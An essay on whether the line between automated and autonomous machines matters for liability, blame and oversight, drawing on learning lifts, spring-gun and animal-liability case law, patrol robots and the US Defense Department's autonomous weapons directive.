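# Whether the Difference Between Automated and Autonomous Machines Matters for Liability, Blame and Oversight

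## What the two words mean and what is made to depend on them

Machines that work without a person at the controls are called automated or autonomous. Many people use the words interchangeably. Others call a machine automated if it follows rules that somebody wrote in advance, and autonomous if it is supposed to make some choices of its own. Engineers, legislators and philosophers attach consequences to this difference. Governments have special policies for autonomous weapons, some driving laws treat automated and autonomous cars differently, and some philosophers argue that autonomous machines open a responsibility gap, in which someone should be answerable for a harm but no one fairly can be. All of this assumes that the difference is clear and important enough to help settle who is liable for an accident, who deserves blame for it and who should have been overseeing the machine.

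In one hypothetical office block, an engineer has set the lift doors to stay open for five seconds, but for only three between eight and nine in the morning, when the lobby is full. In another, the lift has no such setting, but its software records who travels where and when, finds the morning rush in the data and shortens the door time accordingly. Lifts that learn do exist. Hitachi describes a learning function that identifies the busy floors at peak times so that the cars serving them can make quicker round trips. *Traffic Prediction for Efficient Elevator Dispatching* (Zheng, Tat Thomas and HuaiBing, 2018) presents a dispatching method built on a statistical model of past passenger traffic.

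Suppose that at 8.40 one morning, in each building, the lift doors close on a slow-moving visitor and break her wrist. Should the visitor to the second building have a better or a worse claim than the visitor to the first? The injuries are the same, and a person's choice lies behind each of them. Someone set the doors in the first building to three seconds, and someone chose to install a lift in the second that would close its doors faster whenever it detected a crowd. The cases can still seem different, because nobody in the second building chose the three seconds.

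### Three meanings of machine autonomy

People use both words inconsistently. Fernández Llorca (2021) found in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* that people use "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "robotic" and "driverless" interchangeably for road vehicles. Paul Scharre, who had helped to shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in a 2014 article for the website Just Security that people use "autonomy" for three different things: the human's role, the machine's complexity and the task the machine takes over.

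The human's role depends on whether and when a person can intervene. If a machine does something and then waits for a person before continuing, the human is "in the loop" and the machine is semi-autonomous. If it continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene, the human is "on the loop". If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop" and the machine is fully autonomous, regardless of how intelligent it is.

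Scharre reports a scale of three words for the complexity of what happens inside a machine. Automatic devices, such as tripwires, toasters and old mechanical thermostats, respond to a simple trigger in a fixed way. Automated devices follow rules set in advance, which may be many and complex; his examples are programmable thermostats and self-driving cars. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines, such as the Nest "learning thermostat", that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could work out directly from their code.

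Scharre thinks it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A car may find its own way to an address that a passenger chose. A toaster and a landmine both run on simple switches, with no human involved once somebody has set them, but nobody would regulate them alike.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, add that these dimensions are independent of one another, as the landmine shows. Once a soldier has armed a simple mine and walked away, nobody authorises the explosion or can call it off, so in terms of the human's role the mine is as autonomous as a machine can be. But its mechanism is just a switch that closes under a certain weight, which puts it at the bottom of the scale of complexity. Scharre thinks mines are usually left out of debates about autonomous weapons for good reason, because the device is simple and therefore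 predictable, a person chose the spot, and the mine has very little freedom of action. The learning thermostat is the reverse case, since it is at the top of the scale of complexity but its owner can overrule it at any moment by turning the dial.

There is no single scale of autonomy with "full autonomy" at the top, as Scharre concludes in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in War on the Rocks. In the plainest sense, an autonomous machine is one that can carry out a task without a person directing it at the time. Anyone who uses the word to mean more than this has to explain the additional meaning.

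### Rules that permit no deviation

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of advisers to the Pentagon, offers an influential definition of autonomy. It classes a system governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation as automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to pursue its goals, using what it knows of the world, itself and the situation. The Board credits the definition to L.G. Shattuck's March 2015 presentation at a workshop on the human role in air transport. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, describe this conception as paramount in defence and cybersecurity studies for the past ten years.

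In 2012 the Board still counted automatic action as autonomy, though four years later it excluded even elaborate automation. The 2012 report, quoted in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), defined autonomy as a capability that lets some action of a system be "automatic" or, within set boundaries, "self-governing".

The newer definition is still in use. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) give the driverless underground train as an example of mere automation. The train may respond differently to different inputs, but it always follows rules that allow no deviation, has no goals of its own and cannot learn. They reserve autonomy for independent decision-making, which they say usually leads a system to learn and modify itself. They also describe degrees of autonomy. At the low end, a system finds the best strategy for a goal someone else has set. Further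 up, it generates its own sub-goals to complete an assigned task, and at the top, it keeps acquiring new skills and goals without a specific task.

The weak point is the phrase about deviation. A program that searches thousands of routes and picks the best one is composing and selecting courses of action while following its rules at every step. In that sense, no ordinary computer program ever deviates. Van Lier and colleagues offer a better test, which is whether the constraints that designers fixed in advance determine the content of the machine's behaviour or only its form. The rule "stop at every station" determines what a train will do, whereas a general heuristic for picking sub-goals leaves open which ones the machine will pick. This test is an improvement, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree, because designers can fix more or less of what a machine will do. They accept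 this when they write that autonomy is not an all-or-nothing property.

Experts also classify the same machines differently. Scharre lists self-driving cars as automated, while the Defense Science Board lists them as autonomous. SAE International (2021), an engineering body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (all roads and conditions an ordinary driver could manage). It advises against using the word "autonomous" at all, partly because autonomy in law means self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

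Driverless airport shuttles are a clearer case. SAE International places them at Level 4, its second-highest level, because they need no human driver on their enclosed course, even as a fallback. Van Lier and colleagues would presumably class them, like the underground train, as not autonomous at all. Both classifications are sensible, because SAE's levels measure how much of the driving is left to a person, while the other scheme measures how much the designers left open.

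### Whether the line is worth keeping

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) makes a practical case for keeping the distinction for software that hunts for security flaws. A company that buys an "autonomous" tool that is only automated may cut back its human supervision. The tool will then meet a situation outside its programming with nobody watching, and in security, adversaries look for such situations. His main example is XBOW, a system that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous and in need of no human input, but the company's own security team reviewed its findings before submitting them.

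Mayoral-Vilches builds a competing tool, and his ranking of products dates from June 2025, a long time ago in this field, but neither fact weakens the argument about labels. A more serious problem is that he gives no example of a security team that relaxed its supervision because of a product's label, so the danger remains a plausible prediction. Knowing which situations the tool handles badly would protect the buyer, and a seller could supply that information without using the word "automated" or "autonomous".

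The label "autonomous" is also said to affect oversight in opposite ways. Mayoral-Vilches fears that it will lead people to watch a machine less, because it suggests competence. In debates about weapons, the same label is a reason to demand more human control. Even someone who accepts the distinction must therefore still say whether the heavier duty applies to automated or to autonomous machines.

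*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and informed by a meeting with independent technical experts, states that "there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems" and uses one word for both. It observes that systems people once called autonomous are now considered merely automated. In its legal analysis, the ICRC treats automated and autonomous weapons as interchangeable, partly because even a very simple weapon can find and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC worries that the user of such a weapon will not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, which can happen whether its software is simple or sophisticated.

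The lack of a clear technical boundary between automated and autonomous machines does not matter very much by itself. There is no clear technical boundary between a child and an adult either, but legislators pick an age because age roughly tracks judgment, which matters. Someone who defends the distinction between automated and autonomous machines can likewise accept some unclear cases, but needs to explain what the distinction tracks.

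### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

Calling a machine autonomous does not mean that it has moral autonomy, which is the capacity to act on reasons that one can grasp and answer for. Moral autonomy is the basis for blaming people, and a lift does not have it. Confusing the two senses can make the difference between automated and autonomous machines seem to depend on what makes people answerable for their actions. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Casanovas and Noriega quote, held that a person is autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them.

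Müller (2020) states in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility requires autonomy in the strong, philosophical sense. The technical sense is weaker and comes in degrees, so a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. An argument that goes from "this car is autonomous" to "so the car, and not its maker, must answer for the crash" shifts from the technical sense of "autonomous" to the philosophical one.

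Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, think that a machine cannot at present be a proper object of blame. To hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fitting target for punishment, praise or indignation, and there is no point in directing these at something they cannot affect. On their account, the ability to feel is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog feels pain, yet nobody holds it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. They accept that moral practices change and that this one might.

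On weapons, ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* takes the deflationary view further. It argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that humans wrote, so the commander chooses between a human decision made live and a decision process that humans specified earlier. This is a useful corrective, but it fits a machine with hand-written rules better than one that learned its behaviour from training data, because the people who wrote the learning procedure may not know what it produced.

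### Four criteria and a test

If moral autonomy is out of the picture, some more ordinary feature of the machine has to carry the legal and moral weight. There are four main candidates:

- The no-input criterion: a system is autonomous if it acts without further human input once switched on.
- The selection criterion: a system is autonomous if it, and not a person, picks the particular target or goal. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is of this type, although a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the policy that contains it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.
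- The learning criterion: a system is autonomous if it changes its own rules or behaviour through experience.
- The unpredictability criterion: a system is autonomous if its makers and users cannot foresee its particular acts.

The same machine can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Both lifts satisfy the no-input criterion, as does nearly every machine with a motor and a sensor. Neither satisfies the selection criterion for destinations, because passengers choose the floors. Only one of them learns. The landmine satisfies the no-input criterion and fails the learning criterion. It is hard to classify on selection, since no person picks the victim, but it is strange to say that a pressure switch does. It meets the unpredictability criterion only in part. As the ICRC points out, the process is predictable, because enough weight sets off the mine, but the outcome is not, because nobody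 knows who will step on it or when.

One way to test whether any of these features matters in its own right is to compare two systems that are alike in danger, use and human knowledge but fall on opposite sides of the line, and ask whether liability or duties should differ. The lifts are nearly such a pair. If both makers knew that the doors might close after three seconds in a busy hour, it is hard to see why the visitor's claim should depend on whether an engineer set the busy hour or the lift learned it from a month of traffic data. If the maker of the learning lift had no way of knowing, the cases may well differ, but because of the maker's ignorance. That ignorance would matter equally if the fixed lift had come from a supplier who kept the setting secret.

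Defenders of the distinction between automated and autonomous machines can object that the test is unfair. Machines that learn are often harder to predict, so holding human knowledge constant removes what made learning important. This objection is partly right. The test has little force against the unpredictability criterion, because that criterion is about what people can foresee. The other criteria can also be defended, because a feature that does not matter in itself may still be a convenient and acceptable proxy for one that does, as age is for judgment. Whether it is a good proxy is a factual question, and the answer may differ between weapons, cars and trading software.

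### The legal ideas

Most of the disputes about harm belong to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Its central idea is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. An article in Lawfare explains that a person or company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Claims that machines are unpredictable therefore carry the most weight on the question of foreseeability. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, treats foreseeability as central to tort law and notes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Huberman adds that when a machine learns, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. This difficulty is easy to overstate, because courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable,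 not its exact course. A lift maker can know that fast-closing doors hurt people who move slowly without having predicted this visitor at 8.40.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour has to pay for the damage, however well he built the fence.

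Product liability covers defects in manufacture or design, and missing warnings. It is often less strict than it sounds. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* reports that an influential 1998 restatement of American law judges designs by weighing risk against utility, which brings design cases close to negligence. American product law also has a malfunction doctrine, which sometimes lets a claimant prove a defect from the nature of the accident without showing which part failed. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply a similar doctrine in negligence cases involving AI models.

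Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, pay for the wrong of another. If a lift company's technician carelessly disconnects a door sensor, the company may owe damages even though its managers did nothing wrong. The doctrine applies only when someone else has committed a wrong, which a lift cannot do.

An intervening act is a later act that breaks the legal chain between an earlier act and the harm. Suppose a manufacturer delivers a lift with no defects, and a caretaker tapes over the sensor to save time. If someone is injured, a court may decide that the caretaker caused the injury, not the manufacturer. A manufacturer might therefore like to describe an autonomous machine's behaviour as an intervening act.

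### Who pays, who is to blame, who must watch

These doctrines mostly determine who pays. Blame and supervision are separate matters, as Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate with a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, killing colleagues, she has caused the deaths, but nobody would condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible. Whatever happens to the tube, her job makes her responsible for tasks such as checking the glass for cracks. Lauwaert and Oimann leave aside legal liability, which is different again, since the neighbour with the excellent fence has to pay for the car without deserving blame.

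The line between automated and autonomous machines might therefore matter to one of these questions and not to the others. Even if the two visitors in the lift example should recover the same damages and nobody in either building deserves condemnation, the oversight duty could still differ. This is the duty to watch a system, review its decisions or be ready to stop it. An inspector who checks the fixed lift's door timer in January knows what it will be in June, unless somebody changes the setting. The learning lift can change its own timing, so a January reading is of little use for predicting June's, and somebody has to check again.

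## Spring guns and dangerous animals: older law on harm done in the owner's absence

Property owners set dangerous devices to operate in their absence long before anyone built a lift that learns. A spring gun is a firearm that fires when someone disturbs a wire attached to its trigger. It is automatic, but it also meets the no-input criterion, because its owner may be asleep or miles away when it fires. Since at least 1820, English and American judges have had to decide whether the owner is legally responsible for the shot.

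### The spring-gun cases

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man trespassed in a wood where he knew the owner had set spring guns, and he set one off by accidentally treading on a wire. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim (Bohlen and Burns, 1926, *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*). One of the judges, Holroyd, reasoned that a trespasser who knows about the guns fires the gun himself, so the shot is his act and not that of the person who set the gun. Holroyd accepted that this would not be true of a trespasser who did not know about the guns.

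The Court of Common Pleas decided a case of that sort eight years later, in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house, and thieves had taken at least £20 worth of flowers and roots. He set a spring gun, ran its wires across the paths and gave no warning. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun shot him. The court held that Bird should recover damages. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, thought the lack of a warning showed that Holbrook wanted to injure trespassers rather than deter them. Justice Burrough said that if Holbrook had been there, he would have had no right even to detain Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

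In the United States, the Iowa Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney had inherited an unoccupied farmhouse, and for ten years intruders had been breaking its windows and taking household goods. In June 1967 she and her husband Edward fixed a shotgun to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom doorknob, so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had broken in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door. The shot destroyed part of his shin bone, and he spent 40 days in hospital.

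The jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation, mostly for pain and lasting disability, since his medical bills and lost wages came to less than $3,600. It added $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the judgment but did not decide whether punitive damages are allowed in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. Katko paid a $50 fine for the theft.

Legislators have also acted against spring guns. *Ilott v Wilkes* caused such an outcry that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a dwelling house at night. The later version, in the Irish Statute Book's *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, covers any "spring gun, man trap, or other engine" of that kind. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap for people that can seriously injure them.

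In a 2008 judgment published by The National Archives, the English Court of Appeal considered whether a more modern device could be an "engine" under the 1861 Act. The judges conceded that it might have helped to know how the device worked, but they very much doubted that expert engineering evidence was admissible on the question. The offence depends on what a device can do to a person and what the person who set it intended, so a sophisticated mechanism would not take a device outside the Act.

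### One rule for the device and the person

Under *Katko*, a landowner may not do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. The court took this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an unofficial but influential summary of American law. Edward Briney had no right to shoot a man for stealing jars from an empty house, so he had no right to set up a shotgun to do it. The court also quoted the US Supreme Court's remark that an injury from a landowner's spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

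The same comparison can help an owner. Bohlen and Burns found that American courts almost unanimously held that an owner is not liable if his spring gun hits someone he could lawfully have shot in person. In a 1909 Alabama case, a burglar shot by a spring gun while breaking into a shop recovered no damages.

Burrough's maxim is too broad if applied to every device. Bohlen and Burns point out that courts allow barbed wire and spiked railings, even though these can cut a harmless trespasser whom the owner would have no right to cut in person. The injuries are usually slight, people expect such barriers, and no owner can patrol a long boundary all day. The rule is firm only for devices that threaten death or serious injury. This limit does not depend on how independently a device works, since a fence needs as little supervision as a spring gun.

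The Brineys' main defence was that the law permitted spring guns against burglars. Justice Larson, who dissented, complained that the jury had never properly considered whether the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one. Both arguments concern what the Brineys did and intended when they set the gun in June, and neither depends on their absence when it fired in July.

The owner's absence can even make his legal position worse. If a human guard honestly and reasonably mistakes a harmless visitor for a dangerous burglar and shoots him, the guard's employer may have a defence. In *State v Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused that defence to a man who had left a spring gun in an empty house. Bohlen and Burns think the court was right, because with a person present there is always a chance of noticing that the visitor is harmless, a chance that a spring gun does not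 provide. They cite a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the door of a shop.

A patrol robot that could tell a policeman from a burglar as reliably as a good guard would weaken this reason for treating devices more harshly. Its owner might then have a fair claim to the guard's defence. But that claim would depend on the robot's accuracy, so the owner of a simple machine with an excellent badge reader might have a stronger claim than the owner of a learning machine with poor vision.

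### Who shot Katko?

Edward Briney was miles away when the gun went off. Philosophers of action have nevertheless given reasons for taking "Briney shot Katko" literally, rather than as a legal fiction judges adopted so that somebody would pay.

Joel Feinberg observed that we can stretch or squeeze the description of an action, like an accordion, to include more or fewer of its results. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed Paul. In the same way, we can say that Briney tied a wire to a doorknob, that he set a trap, or that he shot a man.

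Donald Davidson put the principle more simply: "an agent causes what his actions cause". He also held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an action is something a person does that is intentional under some description. Briney testified that he did not intend to injure anyone. Even if so, he did intend to point a loaded shotgun at a door and wire it to the handle, and for Davidson that is enough to make the shooting his action. Briney had finished acting by the end of 11 June. When Katko opened the door on 16 July, "Briney shot Katko" became a true description of what Briney had done, and no second agent was needed to make it true.

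Some philosophers reject Davidson's view. *Agents and Their Actions* argues that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two are not typically the same action. Setting the trap and shooting Katko would then be two actions, but both would still be Briney's, because he shot Katko by setting the trap. The case therefore does not depend on whether Davidson was right that they are one action.

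The accordion effect explains why Briney's absence does not affect whether he shot Katko, but it does not establish that he deserves blame. Peter killed Paul by opening a door, but nobody should blame him if he had no reason to think that this would frighten anyone to death. Briney is to blame because he knew that a shotgun blast would seriously injure a person's leg.

The accordion effect also has a limit. As Fockner notes, causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. If Briney had persuaded a neighbour to sit in the bedroom and shoot whoever came in, Briney would have helped to bring the shooting about, but the neighbour would have shot Katko. Because Briney used a wire and a spring instead, he was the one who shot Katko. The law of intervening acts depends on a similar difference between people and things.

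### What a machine would need to break the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of intervening acts in *Causation in the Law*. They thought that a later human act normally breaks the causal chain only if it is free, deliberate and informed, and that a highly abnormal event or coincidence could also break it. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compares these two principles, choice and abnormality, with experiments on how people pick out causes, and finds both empirically well founded. The experiments are evidence about ordinary judgment, which may be a poor guide to who should pay.

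Two English cases about straying animals, described in *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016), fit the principle of choice well. In *Hole v Ross-Skinner*, someone, apparently poachers, cut a wire fence at night, and a horse got out and collided with a car. The landowner was not liable, which fits the principle because the poachers knew they were opening a fence. In *Wilson v Donaldson*, walkers left a farm gate open, and cattle wandered through a neglected neighbouring farm onto a road. The farmer was liable because the walkers could not have known that an open gate would let cattle reach the traffic. They were therefore not informed in the relevant sense. Neither court treated the animals' own movement to the road as an intervening act.

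Katko opened the bedroom door freely and deliberately, but he did not know about the gun. The trespasser in *Ilott* knew about the guns but fired one by accidentally treading on the wire. Holroyd's argument therefore fails by Hart and Honoré's standard. Bohlen and Burns similarly object that someone who braves a danger has not agreed to be hurt. Holroyd did at least attribute the shot to the trespasser, who was a more sensible candidate for the intervening agent than the gun.

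To meet the same standard, a machine would have to do much more than operate unattended. To act deliberately, it would have to knowingly choose to injure a person. To be informed, it would have to understand what an injury is and why it matters. To act freely, it would at least have to be able to refuse. Together these requirements come close to moral autonomy. A patrol robot can plan its own route and decide whom to follow without meeting any of these requirements.

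The standard would be too low if it counted every kind of agency. *Agents and Their Actions* also maintains that there are inanimate agents, and there is a legitimate sense in which acid acts on metal. But if this kind of agency broke the causal chain, a spring gun would break it too, and Katko would have lost his case.

Suppose a future robot met the full standard, so that it understood what it was doing and could refuse, and it shot a trespasser anyway. Perhaps the robot, not its owner, would then have shot him, but the owner would not automatically escape responsibility. Someone who tells a human guard to shoot trespassers is responsible for that order, and employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees choose to commit. Without a similar rule for robots, the owner with the most sophisticated robot would have the best defence, and the injured person would have a claim against a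 machine with no money.

If no machine meets the standard, responsibility could spread too far, from the owner to the manufacturer and on to whoever sold the wire. Hart and Honoré's principle of abnormality prevents some of this, and so does the requirement in negligence that the kind of harm be foreseeable. If lightning set off a properly stored gun, its owner would have a good argument that he did not cause the injury. A robot's owner might argue the same if the robot did something bizarre that nobody could have expected. The strength of this excuse would depend on how strange the event was, whether or not it was called the robot's decision.

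### Liability for animals

Animals are a harder test than guns because they move themselves, learn from experience and surprise the people who know them best. A dog meets all four criteria of autonomy better than most machines do, but nobody holds it morally responsible. If independence without moral autonomy could relieve an owner of liability, the law on animals should contain examples.

Mulheron explains that the old common law treated keepers of wild and domestic animals differently. Keepers of wild animals, such as lions and elephants, were strictly liable for the harm the animals did. Judges presumed that these keepers knew of the danger, and the presumption could not be rebutted. Keepers of domestic animals, such as dogs, horses and bees, were strictly liable only if they actually knew that the particular animal had a vicious tendency to do that kind of harm. In one case, a nine-year-old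 girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

American courts apply a similar known-propensity rule. The Kansas case *Carr v Vannoster* states that if the keeper of a domestic animal knows or has reason to know that it is abnormally dangerous for its kind, he is liable for the harm it does, even if he took "the utmost care" to prevent it.

The law classes animals as wild or domestic by species, which is only a proxy for the danger a particular animal presents, so the results can be odd. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel at a London zoo crushed a man's hand in its teeth while he was feeding it apples. The court accepted that camels are domestic animals, because people around the world use them to carry loads. The zoo was not liable, since it did not know that this camel might bite. The Irish Law Reform Commission later pointed out that a circus zebra may be tame and a dog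 untamed and dangerous, although the zebra counts as wild and the dog as domestic.

In England, the Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules with a scheme that still divides animals into two groups. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown animals are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable, subject to some defences. For other animals, the claimant must prove that the damage was likely, or was likely to be severe if it happened. The claimant must also show that the damage was due to a characteristic that is abnormal for the species, or normal only in particular circumstances, and that the keeper knew of it.

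*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows how far this liability extends. Something that nobody ever identified frightened three horses at night. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a dual carriageway, where one of them hit a car and badly injured the driver. The horses' keepers had fenced the field adequately, were not negligent, and could not have predicted what would happen that night. The House of Lords nevertheless held the keepers liable, by three votes to two, because horses behave this way when they panic and the keepers knew that.

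People who call a learning machine unpredictable have often shown only that nobody can foresee its particular acts. The keepers in *Mirvahedy* were liable even though nobody could foresee their horses' particular acts.

An animal's keeper has a stronger defence, at least in negligence, if they could not reasonably have expected even the kind of behaviour that caused the harm. In *Whippey v Jones*, a 12.5-stone Great Dane bounded into a runner and knocked him down a slope, breaking his ankle. The dog had never jumped up at anyone before, so its owner had no reason to expect it and was not negligent.

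Even when an animal chooses its own target, the legal inquiry can still focus on its handler rather than the animal. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police*, a police dog slipped its collar when its handler fell, and bit a policeman instead of the man they were chasing. The court asked whether the handler had been careless and decided that he had not.

### A gun, a dog and a robot

Suppose three warehouse owners want to stop thieves. One sets a spring gun, one lets a savage dog loose, and one buys a patrol robot that learns from experience how to find intruders and bring them down. Each owner knows that an intruder will probably end up with a broken leg, wants that to happen, and posts no warning. Under the selection and learning criteria, the gun counts as automated, while the dog and the robot count as autonomous.

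An intruder's claim probably should not depend on which warehouse he entered, because all three owners arranged to inflict a serious injury that they had no right to inflict in person. Like the dog's owner, the robot's owner did not choose the exact movement that caused the injury. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, treats *Katko* as a guide to the use of security robots, and *Katko* is a good guide for cases like this one.

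The law treats guard dogs more leniently than spring guns. In the Court of Appeal's *Cummings v. Granger* (1976), an untrained Alsatian that was loose in a scrapyard at night badly bit a barmaid. Like the man in *Ilott*, she had known of the danger when she entered. The conditions for strict liability under the Animals Act were satisfied, but the keeper escaped liability through a defence against claims by trespassers. Unlike a spring gun, the typical guard dog can be heard from outside, is less likely to kill, and recognises at least some of the people who are allowed in.

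These differences explain the leniency better than the dog's autonomy does. Autonomy as such does not reduce an owner's liability, because a keeper who knew that his dog was savage is worse off than one who did not, even though both dogs are equally autonomous. It does not increase liability either, since the dog's owner is no more liable than the owner of the gun.

The comparison is less straightforward if the robot's owner does not know that it might hurt anyone. Under the known-propensity rule, he might escape strict liability for the first injury, as the zoo did in *McQuaker*. Under the rule for wild animals, he would be liable. Whether a robot should be treated like a lion or a camel depends on how much harm robots of that kind tend to do and how familiar they are. Its ability to learn does not decide this, because lions and camels both learn.

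The Guard Dogs Act 1975 prohibits the use of a guard dog on premises unless a handler capable of controlling it is there or the dog is tied up. According to Hansard (1977), the High Court confirmed in *Hobson v Gledhill* that nobody need stay on the premises if the dog cannot roam freely. The duty to supervise thus depends on whether the dog can reach people, and a chain can replace the handler. A fence or a locked door could do the same for a patrol robot, though somebody would still have to recheck the robot from time to time, as with the learning lift.

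### Animals are not designed or updated

One objection to this comparison is that a manufacturer has more control over a robot than a keeper has over an animal. The manufacturer can choose what the robot will try to do, test it in a thousand simulated warehouses, limit its force and change its behaviour overnight with a software update. People breed and train dogs and horses, but they cannot design or test them in these ways.

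A manufacturer chooses a machine's goals and limits, which is a reason to hold it more responsible for the harm the machine does. In some ways it is closer to Edward Briney, who chose where to point the gun, than to the keeper of a frightened horse. An owner who buys a finished robot and has no access to its software is more like an ordinary keeper. He did not make the robot, but he chose to keep it on his premises and benefits from it.

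Strict liability for animals never depended on the keeper having designed them. In *Mirvahedy*, Lord Nicholls described two competing considerations. A keeper chooses to keep an animal that he knows to be dangerous in some circumstances, but everyone has to accept the ordinary risks of animals that people commonly keep. Both considerations apply to machines. The second would become stronger as patrol robots became more common, although a common machine can still be too dangerous to leave alone with the public.

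The objection has more force against the known-propensity rule. That rule relies on an animal's record, which is useful because animals change fairly slowly. Hector's peaceful past was good evidence about how he would behave in the park. A robot's four peaceful years are much weaker evidence if its manufacturer replaced its software last night. An injury by one robot may also be evidence about every robot that runs the same software, whereas one dog's bite is very little evidence about other dogs. A known-propensity rule for robots would therefore have to cover what the manufacturer had learned from the whole fleet, and treat a major update as a reason to test the machine again.

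## The Pentagon's test: a weapon that selects and engages targets

Judges in the spring-gun cases ruled after a device had hurt someone, but a defence ministry has to decide in advance which weapons need special scrutiny. The US Defense Department uses the selection criterion to make that decision. It issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive creates an oversight duty by specifying which officials must examine a weapon before the armed forces may use it. It leaves liability and blame to other rules.

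*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reprints the revised directive with comments by Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original. The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact, as long as a person decides what it will attack.

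The wording on further intervention is equivalent to the no-input criterion. A homing missile meets that criterion after leaving the aircraft, so the difference between the two classes depends on the word "select". The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

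### What the label triggers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group of three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or will otherwise stop or request instructions. They also check that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new review.

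Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. In 2023 the department added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are exempt too, and the directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

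These exemptions suggest that the drafters did not think machine selection alone was enough to require senior review. A supervised gun that picks out incoming rockets is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but it is exempt from the review because it shoots at rockets and someone can switch it off.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officers have misunderstood this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements at a counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that no such requirement exists and that the policy expressly exempted the applications he thought it prohibited. Human Rights Watch had misread the directive in a similar way. *Decoding the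 Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) says the organisation called the 2012 text the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons.

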